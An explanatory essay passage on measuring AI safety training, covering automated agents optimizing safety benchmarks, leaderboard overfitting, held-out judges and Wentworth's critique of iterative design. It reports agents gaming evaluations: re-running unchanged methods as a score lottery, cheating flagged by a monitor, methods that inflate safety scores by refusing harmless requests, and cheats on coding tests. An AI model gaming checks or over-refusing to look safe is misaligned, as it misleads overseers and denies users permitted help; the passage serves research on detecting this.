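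For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, a monitor checked its code for forbidden shortcuts, and the method trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator scored the result and posted the score to a shared leaderboard. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure.

Evaluations had separate roles:

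- The agents optimised their scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions.
- The researchers held out a further benchmark. The agents knew that it existed but never saw it.
- Tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's abilities.
- In a final audit with a tool called Petri, one language model invented scenarios to provoke the failure, and a judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10.

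Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed on each benchmark. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They report that the share closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

The gains carried over to the held-out benchmark, where the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so the audit was the only evaluation not used for selection. The chosen methods improved the audit scores for almost every failure and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

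Luck doesn't explain most of this. The benchmarks had about 200 questions on average, and the winner was the best of roughly 150 methods. If all 150 had a true accuracy of 50%, the best would score about 9 points above that by chance on one benchmark, or 5 points above it on a simple average of four. Five points is a tenth of the gap between 50% and a perfect score, but it is enough to change the order of the top few methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the maximum biases the winning score upwards.

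Using several benchmarks was essential. When agents optimised a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model processes), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two unseen tests of the same failure, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed only 2.0% on the other. Three larger teams that each optimised a different jailbreak benchmark had the same problem. The agents had not seen the test questions in any of these runs, so keeping questions secret doesn't stop a method from fitting one benchmark's style.

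Even with several benchmarks, the final gains on a leaderboard may have brought little real improvement. Chen and colleagues audited methods ranked at different positions on two leaderboards, using 100 conversations for each. Lower scores indicate safer behavior.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
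| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from moving from the bottom to the middle. Over-fitting at the top would produce this pattern, but so would an audit that can't detect small improvements, and four methods per failure are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Some agents deliberately tried to exploit luck. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged attempt, a lucky re-run, reached the top three of a leaderboard.

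The held-out test for power-seeking was less demanding than some of the others because it used unseen games from a collection the agents had already optimised against. Claude models also proposed the methods, conducted the audits and judged them, so a weakness they share could go unnoticed. An audit stops being an independent check once agents optimise for its score. In a later run, Claude Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, but no separate audit measured how much of that gain would carry over.

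### Held-out judges, human labels and new tests

A second judge can expose the mistakes of the first if it has no part in training or selection. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family score the same answers every 20 steps, on prompts unlike those used in training. A gap between the two scores means little by itself, because one judge may be stricter. Suppose the training judge's score rises from 60% to 80%. If the second judge's score rises from 50% to 70%, the gap stays the same and nothing suggests exploitation. If it rises only to 52%, the policy has probably learned to exploit the training judge's mistakes.

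A constant bias in either judge can't create or hide such a divergence, but mistakes that both judges share can hide it. Zhou combined judges from three model families, and they still accepted 65% of a trained policy's wrong answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. On medical and scientific answers, each model agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. But the panel uses the same rubric as the training judge, so it can't detect when the rubric leaves out something important.

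A held-out judge's scores can also become less reliable with reuse. A team that consults the judge every 20 steps of a 1,000-step run and keeps the best-scoring version is choosing among 50 scores, so the highest may be partly due to chance. That version needs a fresh test before the team can rely much on its score.

Human labels provide a standard that doesn't depend on another model, but 15 are too few. If a judge's true agreement with people is about 80%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 labelled cases. Those cases must also stay out of tuning, because if developers revise the judge's instructions whenever it gets one wrong, the labels become training data.

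Hidden tests can catch some cheating on programming problems. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that no outright cheat passed all the hidden tests on clearly specified problems. However, some honest solutions may fail because a problem is ambiguous, and some agents cheated without passing even the visible tests. *EvilGenie* describes hidden tests as a useful first filter that reduces how often a more expensive language-model judge is needed.

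Changing the questions regularly can remove luck from old comparisons, as the new image tests did. It can also add luck if candidates are tested on different questions, which is how the agents at Meta went wrong. Developers should therefore test every policy in a comparison on the same questions and change the questions only between comparisons. They should also re-test the old policy on the new questions, which may be harder.

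### Problems developers can't see

All these checks assume that somebody knows what to measure. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that this assumption is the central weakness of aligning AI by trial and error. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks that humanity probably survives if this process works for advanced AI, that most of the danger therefore lies in cases where it fails, and that alignment researchers should concentrate on those cases.

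An evaluation can fail when it rewards the absence of visible problems. In Wentworth's example, a software company pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. They fix some faults, but they also make the software fail silently. Wentworth argues that RLHF has the same effect, because it rewards behaviour that looks good to people and so favours mistakes they consistently overlook. The policy doesn't have to be capable or deceptive for this to happen.

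Another problem is not knowing what to ask. Someone might use an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, test it thoroughly and publish the plans without asking whether it could easily become a bomb. Other dangers appear too slowly for tests to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run smoothly, and a laboratory test would have needed decades to reveal the harm. An AI could warn about such dangers, but people without the relevant knowledge might be unable to tell a correct warning from a false one.

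Wentworth also draws on Paul Christiano's argument that trial and error suits goals with quick, measurable results. It can find the best way to persuade somebody to vote for a candidate, but it is much less useful for helping that person work out whether the candidate deserves the vote, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help succeeded.

The experiments with automated researchers support part of this argument. In one run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents optimised ten safety measures together. The highest-scoring method reached 48 on a scale where 100 means every gap closed, while the best method that passed all checks reached 22. The evaluator rejected the higher-scoring method because it refused too many harmless requests, and 69 of the 73 rejected methods had this fault. The researchers had expected agents to find this shortcut and had added a check for it. Without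 the check, they would have seen only a model that looked much safer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is new or rare and has no benchmark.

A strong reply to Wentworth is that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and the balance depends on how developers use it. Critics trained to point out errors, held-out audits and better human labels could all make more problems visible. If success requires a certain level of reliability, these improvements could get developers to that level. Showing that some problems stay hidden is therefore not enough to show that trial and error will fail.

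Some extra research on a process that companies already work on reveals problems that customers would never report, as the audits in Anthropic's study were meant to do. A defender of Wentworth's argument can answer that companies already fix the problems their customers and engineers notice, so extra research matters only if ordinary commercial work would fall just short of what is needed, which there is little reason to expect. But this answer assumes that the extra research does more of what companies already do.

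The disagreement is partly about how far lessons from today's systems extend. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers an AI that accepts correction in situations resembling its training, and asks whether careful iteration could make it accept correction everywhere. Even this relatively hopeful essay concludes that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and probably fail.

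Developers can deliberately train a hidden fault into a model and check whether a separate team's tests detect it, before problems appear in use. Each fault the team misses points to a gap in the tests that ordinary use might not have revealed for years. The method covers only faults that somebody can imagine and build, so it can't measure how many others remain.
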